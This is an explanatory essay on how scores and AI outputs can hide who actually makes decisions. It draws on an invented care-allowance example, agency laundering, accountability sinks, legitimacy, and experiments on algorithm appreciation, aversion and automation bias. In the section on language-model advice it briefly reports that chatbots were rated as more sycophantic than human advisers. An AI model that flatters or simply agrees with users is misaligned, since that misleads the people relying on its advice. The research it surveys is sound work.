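# How AI outputs can disguise who actually holds decision-making power

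## What it means for an AI output to hide who decides

An AI output is what an AI system gives its users, such as a score, a ranking, a label or a written answer. Governments and companies use these outputs to decide who receives a benefit, who gets a job interview or how long an insurer pays for care. Before any output appears, people have chosen what the system should aim at, what information it should use and what should follow from its results. Those choices are a form of power over the people they affect, who often cannot see who made them. An output can seem free of anyone's interests or opinions whether or not it is. Philosophers, lawyers and sociologists have several names for the ways power is hidden like this, and most of their ideas do not depend on AI, since a committee or a rule book can also hide who decides.

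### One score from start to finish

Suppose a regional government pays a care allowance of 400 a month to people who struggle to live at home. Applications exceed the budget, so the care agency buys a scoring system. For each applicant the software counts the daily tasks, out of five, that the person cannot do alone (T), counts hospital stays in the past year (H) and records whether the person lives alone (L, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no). It then computes

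score = 10T + 5H + 15L

and the agency pays everyone who reaches the cut-off.

Several people had to make choices before this system could run. The minister chose the goal, which was to keep people out of nursing homes. If the goal had been to relieve exhausted relatives, the system would be unlikely to give points for living alone. A project manager at the agency chose hospital records and an old questionnaire as the data because the agency already had them. Neither covers the health of the relative who provides the care. An analyst at the software company that developed the system (the developer) chose the weights of 10, 5 and 15. The finance director of the agency, which uses the system to make decisions (the deployer), chose the cut-off. The head of operations wrote the rule on when a human reviewer can replace the system's result, which is called an override. Under that rule, a caseworker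 may override a score only if someone entered a fact wrongly. A lawyer drafted the appeal process, in which a panel can re-check the facts and the addition.

Six people apply.

| Applicant | Tasks (T) | Stays (H) | Lives alone | Score | Cut-off 40 | Cut-off 50 | Cut-off 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | yes | 65 | paid | paid | paid |
| Boris | 5 | 1 | no | 55 | paid | paid | refused |
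| Chen | 3 | 1 | yes | 50 | paid | paid | refused |
| Dora | 4 | 1 | no | 45 | paid | refused | refused |
| Emil | 2 | 1 | yes | 40 | paid | refused | refused |
| Farah | 3 | 0 | no | 30 | refused | refused | refused |

The formula is the same at every cut-off. With a cut-off of 40, the agency pays five people and spends 2,000 a month; with 50, it pays three and spends 1,200; with 60, it pays only Ana. The finance director picked 50 because the budget was 1,200, without considering Dora's needs.

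The weights matter as much. If the analyst had given living alone 5 points instead of 15, Chen would have fallen to 40 while Dora stayed on 45. With the same budget, the finance director would then have set the cut-off at 45, and the agency would have paid Dora and refused Chen. The analyst, who worked at a software company and had never heard of Chen or Dora, therefore chose between them by setting the weights.

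The agency writes to tell Dora that she scored 45 and that support starts at 50. When she calls, her caseworker agrees that her husband's back is bad and that he cannot go on lifting her, but the facts on file are correct, so the caseworker has no power to override the score. The appeal panel adds up the points again and gets 45. Everyone Dora has dealt with can truthfully tell her that they had no control over the decision, and she has not spoken to any of the six people who shaped it.

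This system's arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to do on paper. A machine-learning system derives its weights from past records, but somebody still chooses those records and the outcome to predict. The cut-off, the override rule and the appeal process are still ordinary management decisions. With a chatbot, written instructions from the company that built or runs it can help determine its output, as the weights do here.

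The example is invented but not far-fetched. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how, in 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess disabled residents at home and hired a software company to automate the assessment, hoping to save money. The new system cut an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems", and it left nearly half of recipients worse off. In federal court, agency officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and the people who wrote the algorithm could not or would not explain it. The court ordered the agency to stop using it. The paper also describes a benefits system in Colorado that applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public consultation normally required for new regulations. Some of the rules contradicted state law. The programmers had introduced such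 errors mostly through inattention, so a system can obscure who holds power even when nobody meant it to.

### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, give the most exact account of what goes wrong when someone benefits from the concealment of who decides. They call it agency laundering, by comparison with money laundering. A criminal mixes illicit cash with the takings of an honest business so that nobody can tell where it came from. Similarly, a decision-maker can mix their own choices with the workings of a process so that it is hard to tell who made them.

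Their account rests on the view that a person is morally responsible for an outcome when three conditions hold. The person has a relevant duty, either from a role or simply as a moral agent; something the person did is a key part of why the outcome happened; and the person was able to avoid acting blindly, which includes having access to the relevant facts. On this view, other people may fairly ask a responsible person what their reasons were and what they intended. Laundering is wrong because it stops people from asking, or sends them to ask in the wrong place.

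The definition has five conditions, all of which must hold. Rubel and colleagues apply it to the Houston school district, which used a statistical model called EVAAS to judge teachers by their pupils' test results.

1. *The agent is morally responsible for some area of decisions.* The district hires, promotes and dismisses its teachers.
2. *The agent gives some other process, person or thing a causal part in those decisions.* The district brought EVAAS scores into its decisions about staff.
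3. *The agent credits that process with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.* The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, and implied as much by using it where jobs were at stake.
4. *Because of this, the agent obscures how far it caused the result.* Pupils' progress and a teacher's contribution to that progress are different quantities. The American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores that such models use. By talking about the first quantity, the district drew attention away from its own decision to dismiss people over the second.
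5. *As a result, the agent fails to account adequately for what it is responsible for.* The district told teachers that they were losing their jobs for being ineffective, when the scores could not establish that.

Teachers could not easily check the scores either. Each one depended on all the others, so recalculating a single teacher's score meant recalculating everybody's.

*Loomis*, from Wisconsin, is the case that fails the test. A trial judge had seen the defendant's scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and gave him a sentence in the maximum range. The state supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had explained it by independent factors, including the defendant's admitted conduct and his behaviour under earlier supervision. The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and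 required any report that included the scores to carry written warnings about the tool's limits. Rubel and colleagues accept that COMPAS may have had some influence and that using it implies it is useful and fair. But the ruling makes the trial judge responsible for the sentence and requires them to give their own reasons, so condition five fails and there is no laundering.

That verdict is a little generous. Rubel and colleagues notice that the judge might have been confabulating, or finding reasons afterwards for a conclusion the score had suggested. They reply that the judge would then be hiding the tool's influence and not the court's. This preserves the definition, but the defendant still gets a false account of how the decision was made. People sometimes follow a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias), so requiring judges to write down independent reasons is only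 a limited safeguard.

Under Rubel and colleagues' definition, an organisation can launder its agency even when the underlying decision was right, because the wrong lies in blocking the demand for reasons. They leave open whether laundering has to be intentional, although they think their definition is compatible with doing it by accident. An investigator may therefore not need to prove a motive to establish laundering, though it is less clear how much accidental laundering matters morally.

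Whether the care agency hides who decides depends on what it tells Dora. If it says only that her score fell below the threshold for support, and describes the score as an objective measure of need, it presents the finance director's budget as a fact about her. All five conditions then look satisfied. If it tells her that it had money for three people, that it set the threshold at 50 for that reason, and that the finance director will answer questions about it, the fifth condition fails. Dora gets no money in either case, but with the second explanation she knows whom to argue with.

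### When nobody, or the wrong person, answers

Some philosophers think there is a responsibility gap with certain machines, meaning that nobody is responsible for what they do. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that because a learning system can change its own rules while it operates, neither its maker nor its owner has enough control to be responsible for its actions. One of his examples is a toy robot that learns its way around a new home and injures a child. Rubel and colleagues take no position on whether true gaps exist, but they ask what the manufacturer did before the accident. It may have sold a heavy, mobile and unpredictable robot for use around toddlers without testing whether it could knock one over, and it can certainly answer for that decision. If the manufacturer responds that machine learning is opaque and nobody could have known, its appeal to a gap is a form of laundering.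 There is no gap in Dora's case, because a particular person chose every number in it.

Sometimes the wrong person gets blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a human who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and those behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system, when cooling water was actually draining away through a jammed valve. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks instead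 of closing the reactor. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the story left out the people who had designed the controls and run the plant. In the care agency, the obvious person to blame is the caseworker, whose name is on Dora's letter and who may be the only person Dora ever confronts.

An accountability sink leaves Dora with no one to whom complaining would make any difference. The term comes from the economist and former banking regulator Dan Davies, who applies it in *The Unaccountability Machine* to systems that hand decisions to a rule book or a set of standard procedures, so that nobody can trace the source of a mistake. A passage quoted in Working Library's *Unaccountability machine* explains that a sink has to break a link, so that the affected person's reaction cannot change how the system operates. Davies's "fundamental law of accountability"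 holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By that law, Dora's caseworker is barely accountable and the appeal panel is accountable only for its arithmetic, while the people who could change the weights and the cut-off never hear from her.

The same system can be both a sink and a laundering device. Davies uses "sink" to describe how an organisation is structured, and a sink may form without anyone having done wrong, while agency laundering is an accusation that a particular person or body has not given an explanation it owes.

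### Why officials reach for numbers

In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) argues that organisations tend to adopt scores because they are weak, not because they are powerful. He examines mechanical objectivity, the ideal of deciding by fixed rules that leave no room for personal judgement. In his account, secure elites have little need of it because people trust them to use their discretion. Weak, contested and exposed professions bind themselves to calculation because outsiders will not take their word for things.

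American accountants are one of his examples. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the profession argued that figures alone often mislead and that accounts need expert interpretation. Regulators feared for investors' confidence and wanted standard categories, and the accountants largely lost. Another example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. It had long relied on patronage from members of Congress who wanted projects in their districts, but a 1936 law required it to show that the benefits of any flood-control project exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railroads, which disliked public competition, sent people to congressional hearings to challenge the Corps's figures and make it explain its sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. A worse dispute began when the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build a dam on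 the Kings River in California. A presidential directive gave the job to the Bureau if irrigation provided the larger share of the benefits, and to the Corps if flood control did. The agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. The dispute lasted more than a decade, and afterwards uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid another.

The Corps's numbers were thus a defence against critics. Porter describes the resulting authority as "power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Others let economists and accountants work close to important decisions because they assume that the rules leave these people nothing to decide. Porter disagrees, because accountants make many judgements under cover of routine computation and people always have to enforce the rules.

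Porter's argument fits the care agency well. A caseworker who refuses Dora on personal judgement risks a complaint, a newspaper story and perhaps a lawsuit, but one who cites a score of 45 can say she is only applying the rules. Because the argument draws on the history of embattled officials, it explains less about the software company, or any private owner who is already free to decide. Such an owner may value the appearance of neutrality for other reasons, like selling a product or avoiding an argument about its contents.

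### The case for impersonal rules

Impersonal rules can still be useful, and Porter's example is income tax. Nobody has discovered a formula for a just tax bill. A tax authority could ask citizens to pay what seems fair, but they would dwell on their hardships. It could instead let wise officials set each person's bill. Those officials might do better than the rules, but local differences would multiply and taxpayers would soon suspect favouritism.

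Davies came to a similar view while writing his book. He says in Salon's interview *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025) that he set out to attack managers who hide behind policy and then had "an attack of intellectual honesty". A modern economy cannot run if individuals must personally make, and answer for, every decision. In a courtroom, people also want the judge to follow written rules, because otherwise they are exposed to the judge's prejudices and whims.

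Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that power sets some people above others, and that rules restore some equality by letting everyone else limit what the powerful may do. Good rules confine a power to its purpose. People know them in advance, and officials apply them the same way to like cases. If Dora's caseworker could hand out allowances at will, the caseworker's cousin might well get one before Dora did.

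Lazar recognizes, though, that consistency can spread harm, since a bad weight affects everyone the system scores and a biased caseworker affects only one caseload. He notes that the head of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could tell engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness over another and so affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, which no individual could previously do outside the proper legislative and judicial channels. A secret formula fails Lazar's standard even if an agency applies it evenly, because he also requires that the community be able to tell that the powerful are keeping to the rules, and that people have some means of contesting decisions and removing those who break them.

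A fair rule differs from a convenient one mostly in whether its author stays available to explain it. Rubel and colleagues illustrate this with two stories about a university department. In the first, the head of department wants to abolish a subject, fills a committee with people who agree, and then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. In the second, the head wants and foresees the same result, but refers the question to a committee because they are sincerely committed to governing the department democratically. An observer would see much the same events in both, but only the first head is hiding a decision that still needs explaining. The second head has to explain why they set up the committee, and can do so.

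### Acceptance and legitimacy

Dora may accept being refused. She might give the score extra weight because it came from an algorithm (researchers call this algorithm appreciation), or feel that the procedure was fair even though the result was not (a matter of procedural justice). But her acceptance is a state of mind, and it does not establish that anyone had the right to make the decision.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse descriptive legitimacy with normative legitimacy. Social scientists, following Max Weber, often call an institution legitimate when the public believes that it is. Stone and Mittelstadt call this descriptive legitimacy, which amounts to acceptance. Normative legitimacy depends on whether those in control are entitled to decide. The two often coincide, but people regarded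 Enron and Volkswagen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect automated systems to widen the gap. People stop questioning what they use every day, and automation gives an illusion of objectivity, which suggests that all is in order. Many systems are also proprietary, so the public could not assess them properly even if it tried.

They also separate the right to decide from the quality of the decision. Suppose you would manage a friend's money far better than the friend does, with more care and better returns. You still have no right to take over the bank account. In the same way, a scoring system might be accurate, efficient and fair, and it would remain an open question why these particular people get to run it. Some philosophers disagree and hold that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. Stone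 and Mittelstadt reply that this leaves a complaint unanswered, namely that one person is ruling another who is supposed to be an equal. (Lazar makes the same division in other words. He keeps "legitimacy" for the way in which people use power and says "authority" for the right to hold it.)

On their argument, an employer or public body that already has a lawful power to decide does not lose it just by using software. They object to automation that creates a new relationship of power, which often happens because organisations bring in outside experts who end up making policy. COMPAS, which is also their example, gave Northpointe an influence over people's liberty that had belonged to the state. A judge in Wisconsin may therefore give full and honest reasons, and launder nothing, even though nobody has explained why a private company should influence the decision.

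Stone and Mittelstadt consider consent too weak to supply the right to make high-stakes decisions with AI, since people can rarely understand these systems or refuse them. A defendant, for example, cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. Reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept can justify constitutional basics, but they don't settle detailed questions such as how much bias or risk to tolerate. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have an equal say over who holds the power.

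Voters in Dora's region elected the government, and the law lets its care agency ration the allowance. That authorizes the minister's decisions and, with some stretching, the finance director's. It is much harder to argue that it authorizes the analyst's decision to count living alone the same as three hospital stays. Dora might well accept that figure if someone showed it to her, but the region's voters never gave the analyst the job of choosing it.

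## Experiments on when people follow a machine's advice

Dora's caseworker was not allowed to depart from the score. Many officials are, and in those cases the people who chose the weights and the cut-off control the result only to the extent that officials follow the machine's advice. How often people follow it depends a good deal on whether they have seen the machine make mistakes and on how hard the advice is to check.

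### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people for an estimate, gave them a piece of advice and then asked for a final estimate. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but the advice itself was identical. The researchers measured its influence with a quantity called weight on advice:

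weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight on advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. In the first experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice was always 163 pounds. Suppose someone first guesses 143 and then moves to 152. The advice was 20 pounds away and they moved 9, so their weight on advice is 9/20, or 0.45. Someone who moved only to 149 would have a weight of 6/20, or 0.30. Logg and colleagues found an average weight of 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for the people's.

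The same gap appeared in tasks that seem much less suited to calculation.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast the chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the man's weight (new participants) | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

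In the last experiment, another 52 people could choose between advice from the algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 chose the algorithm. Contrary to this algorithm appreciation, when Logg and colleagues described the dating task to 119 fellow researchers, they predicted on average that people would give more weight to the human advice.

The "algorithm" in these experiments was an average of earlier participants' answers. The 163-pound estimate came from 415 people, so Logg and colleagues could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm. The crowd's opinion was more persuasive when it was attributed to an algorithm. Something similar happens when an agency attributes an analyst's judgement to a score, but a man's weight has a correct answer (164 pounds in this case), whereas no calculation could establish that living alone deserves 15 points. People in the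 experiments may have trusted the algorithm because they expected it to be accurate, without considering whether it was neutral.

People can also value an algorithm's advice and still follow it only partly. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm had combined 314 people's estimates. The researchers argue that participants should have replaced their own guess with such an average, but participants moved only about a third of the way towards it.

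The preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to rank an American state by its number of departing airline passengers and to choose in advance whose estimate would determine their cash bonus. The share who chose a statistical model was 88% when the alternative was another participant's estimate and 66% when it was their own.

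The preference for algorithmic advice also weakened among experts. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. Both groups guessed a man's weight and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online workers relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals relied little on either. With advice from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers', although the advice was not always good. It put the chance of sanctions over a cyberattack at 12%, and such sanctions were imposed days before the deadline. The professionals' low reliance on advice suggests that experienced caseworkers may be harder to steer with a score than new ones, but a sample of 70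 people recruited through mailing lists is not enough to establish this.

### Algorithm aversion

Logg and colleagues' participants never found out how good the advice was. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people watch an algorithm make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played business school admissions officers. They forecast how well real past students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

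Before the forecasts that counted, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how wrong they were. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw its errors, a third saw both sets of errors, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model was the better bet for every group. In the student task, its forectasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average, and betting on oneself $1.38. But people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat them. Their confidence in the model averaged about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.1 among people who had not seen it. Seeing their own larger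 errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when the alternative was another person's forecasts, and in the airline-passenger task, where people's forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's. The evidence is weakest in the smaller of their two airline studies, where the drop was not statistically significant among people who had seen both sets of forecasts and had seen the model do better.

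Part of the explanation may be that people expect too much of the model. In the larger airline study, participants with no practice expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when its actual rate was 6 in 50. But disappointment does not explain everything. Even among participants who still thought the model more likely than themselves to produce a perfect forecast, those who had seen it err bet on it less often (55%) than those who had not (63%).

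### How both results can hold

The two sets of results are more compatible than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that when Dietvorst's participants had no information about performance, they either preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, review the later research and similarly conclude that both attitudes exist, that they vary with the person and the setting, and that people forgive a human's mistake more readily than a machine's.

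Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments that others had taken as proof that patients always want a human. Patients preferred the human when both providers had performed equally well, but they preferred the AI when they knew that it performed better. Many of Dietvorst's participants, however, rejected a model even after watching it do better. This may be because people who are given a summary of past results don't see the individual mistakes. If so, a software company that advertises an accuracy rate will keep more of its customers' trust than one that shows them 15 cases.

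Officials rarely get the feedback that Dietvorst's participants had. A caseworker who refuses Dora is unlikely to learn what happens to her. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms more willingly when either the algorithm or its errors are out of sight. An agency that does not follow up the people it refuses therefore protects its staff's confidence in the score, even if unintentionally.

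Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will also use an algorithm they know to be imperfect if they can change its forecasts even slightly. This is useful if the algorithm is good. But letting caseworkers move a score by two points might win their cooperation while the analyst's weights still determined the decision in nearly every case.

### Automation bias

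Participants in the advice experiments had time to think about one question, but people who supervise a machine for an hour face a different difficulty, which is to keep checking it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this with a flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated their work as a warning about cockpit design. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka divides automation bias into two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and commission errors when they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or even when other information contradicts it.

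Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button for each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

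Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid nevertheless improved performance overall, from about 84 correct responses to about 89. On the 88 events where it worked, students who had it got 83 right and students without it got 72. On the 12 events where it failed, students with the aid got fewer than 6 right and students without it got nearly all 12 (calculated by subtracting the previous figures from the totals). An organisation that looked only at the average would sensibly keep such an aid. But this would harm the people whose cases the aid got wrong, because the humans who might have caught those errors would have become worse at catching them.

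The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a reviewer can rely on a machine without trusting it much.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone. Adding a second person, ordering students to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not help them notice unannounced events. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked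 more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and these pilots may simply be more careful.

### Selective adherence

People can also follow an algorithm's advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe, which is called selective adherence. Two experiments on public-sector decisions tested for this by showing participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the experiments did not support automation bias. In the second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the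 prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The absence of automation bias here does not refute the cockpit studies. These participants had the contrary evidence in front of them and only one teacher to consider, while Skitka's students had to look for contrary evidence during an hour of other work. Automation bias may depend more on attention than on respect for machines.

Through selective adherence, an AI output can hide the power of the official who uses it. A headteacher might act on a low score for a minority teacher but set aside an equally low score for somebody else. The first teacher's file would show only a decision that the score supports. Even if the developer's model were even-handed, the file would conceal the prejudice of the headteacher, who was supposed to check the score. The finding about stereotypes comes from a single experiment, but an auditor could look for the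 same pattern in real records by comparing whose scores officials override.

### Advice from language models

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that most of the research on reliance that surged around 2020 used systems that predict a label. A chatbot instead gives reasons, and the user can argue with it. The paper describes appropriate reliance as following helpful advice and not following unhelpful advice. A high weight on advice therefore can't be judged good or bad without knowing whether the advice was right.

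In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree. In the conversation logs, the chatbots supplied more facts and more often gave an opinion and justified it. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

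The donors in this experiment showed algorithm appreciation in their opinion of the adviser, but it did not change what they did. The human advisers had no effect either, so the result is not evidence of resistance to machines. A donation also depends on the giver's values, which people may hold more firmly than a guess about a stranger's weight. An official who asks a chatbot whether an applicant meets a legal test is in a different position, because the official may not know the answer and may have no prior view. The experiment does not bear on automation bias, because the donors were not monitoring a stream of events in which they could miss something.

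### The defence that a human reviews every output

Organisations that use AI often respond to criticism by saying that a person reviews each output before anything happens. The US Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for border and immigration enforcement, used this defence in 2026. A White House budget office memo of April 2025 requires federal agencies to apply safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which it defines as systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The safeguards include assessing the system's effects, training staff and letting affected people appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. The department listed several tools that the memo presumes to be high-impact, but classified them as not high-impact, saying that its staff did not fully rely on the outputs.

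In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole. Froude discusses the surveillance towers that the company Anduril makes for the border. Software in a tower scans the camera image for people, vehicles and animals, and alerts border agents when it classifies something as probably a person. The department says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

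The department has a reasonable case, because an alert is not an arrest and the decision to detain someone still belongs to an officer. There is also some evidence that officials do not simply obey such tools. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed front-line officials and found that most of them combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deference was rare. Froude's broadest claim, that nobody can review an output without being influenced by it, is also too broad, because a telephone tip influences officers as well. The memo's test is whether the output is a principal basis for the decision, which requires more than influence.

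Interviews are weak evidence on this point, however. When the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they expected to see but that had not been there. Officials may likewise be sincere but mistaken when they report using their own judgement.

An agent's power over what follows a tower's alert depends largely on when the agent looks at the picture. An agent who studies it before sending a patrol, and often decides not to send one, has real power. If a patrol sets out because an alert arrived, the encounter takes place before anyone has judged whether it should, and Froude is right that the alert is a principal basis for it. In either case, the agent cannot review what the software did not flag, and the department and Anduril still decide what the towers should detect and ignore.

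A reviewer needs the means to disagree. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns that reviewers may "rubber stamp" a decision because they lack the time, context or skills to make their own. They may also follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility, much as Skitka's students did. Dora's caseworker had the context but no authority to act on it. The cockpit studies suggest that a rule to check everything will not help much by itself, even if reviewers have the authority to disagree.

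An agency could use Skitka's method to find out whether its reviewers hold real power. It could add some outputs it knows to be wrong to their ordinary work, with safeguards so that nobody is harmed, and count how many the reviewers catch. The overall override rate would be much less informative. A low rate could mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking, and a high rate could come from reviewers who override only for people they favour. Even an excellent reviewer decides one case at a time. A caseworker with full power to override the system could pay Dora, but the next applicant with 45 points would still start with a refusal.

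## Experiments on whether people find a machine's decision fair

Dora receives the score but does not use it, and she has no say in whether anyone overrides it. Whether she thinks the decision is fair depends partly on procedural justice, and psychologists developed their main theories of procedural justice in the 1970s and 1980s. When researchers later applied those theories to algorithms, participants sometimes rated a machine's decision as much less fair than a person's, sometimes as equally fair, and sometimes as fairer.

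### What makes a procedure seem fair

In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker compared ways of settling legal disputes. They found that people think better of a procedure that lets them present their own evidence and arguments, even when someone else makes the decision. Researchers call this chance to be heard "voice". In 1980, Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for a fair procedure. Researchers now apply them to algorithms, as in *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024). Tom Tyler, who studied why people obey the law, emphasized respectful treatment and trust in the motives of those in charge more.

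The care agency's score meets some of these standards much better than others.

| Standard | What it asks | Dora's case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do the same rules apply to everyone? | Yes. Anyone with her answers gets 45. |
| Absence of bias | Do the decider's interests and prejudices stay out of it? | Apparently, since the caseworker has no discretion. |
| Accuracy | Does the decision rest on good and complete information? | Partly. The formula leaves out her husband's back. |
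| Correctability | Can someone put a bad decision right? | Only if a fact or the addition is wrong. |
| Representativeness | Does the procedure reflect the concerns of the people it affects? | Doubtful. Officials and a software company designed it. |
| Ethicality | Is it compatible with ordinary moral standards? | Open to argument. |
| Voice | Can she put her case to someone who will consider it? | Her caseworker listened but could not act. |
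| Respect and trust | Do officials treat her with dignity and mean well? | The letter gave her two numbers. |

The entry for bias needs careful interpretation, because someone who calls the score neutral may be right that it is free of the caseworker's bias but overlook the influence of the finance director, who had a budget to protect.

People also differ in which of these standards they care about. In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Schenk (2025) asked 793 students in Switzerland whether it would be permissible for a criminal court to let an AI system decide cases. Both the impersonal application of rules and the capacity to understand other people's feelings affected their answers. AI's lack of empathy counted against it most among students with a strong need for contact and solidarity with others.

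### Tasks that seem to need a human

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, had 228 Americans each read one of four short stories about a worker. In each story, either a manager or an algorithm made a decision, and participants rated how fair the decision was from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Made by a manager | Made by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a maintenance task in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 |
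| Calling in a café worker at a few hours' notice | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker from recorded calls | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The differences for the factory and the café were not statistically significant. The café scores were low because participants objected to the short notice, whoever gave it. The differences for hiring and evaluation were large and went against Lee's prediction. Lee had expected people to prefer the algorithm for these tasks because they leave the most room for a manager's prejudice, but participants doubted that software could recognise a good candidate or interpret a tone of voice.

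The factory story is the most interesting for the question of who holds power, because people rated the manager and the algorithm similarly but gave different reasons. Those who read about a manager tended to say that assigning work was the manager's job and that the manager was qualified to do it. Many of those who read about an algorithm said instead that it was efficient, had no bias and treated everybody by the same rules. In both versions, the worker has to do the task and somebody in the company has arranged for him to get it. Yet replacing the word "manager" with "algorithm" largely removed authority from people's explanations. A few participants did consider the people behind the software, and one remarked that people program computers and people are imperfect.

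These comments come from a small survey in which only about 30 people read each version. Participants were also judging how a stranger was treated, and Lee never told them whether the job applicant got his interview.

### Being reduced to a number

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, examined what people think an algorithm leaves out. They told 199 people that a company was promoting, or laying off, half of its workforce. On average, participants rated the fairness of the process 4.92 out of 7 when managers chose the workers and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 compared with 6, but gave less consideration to leadership, attitude and potential. Newman and colleagues call this perceived reductionism, the belief that an algorithm turns people's qualities into figures and judges the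 figures out of context.

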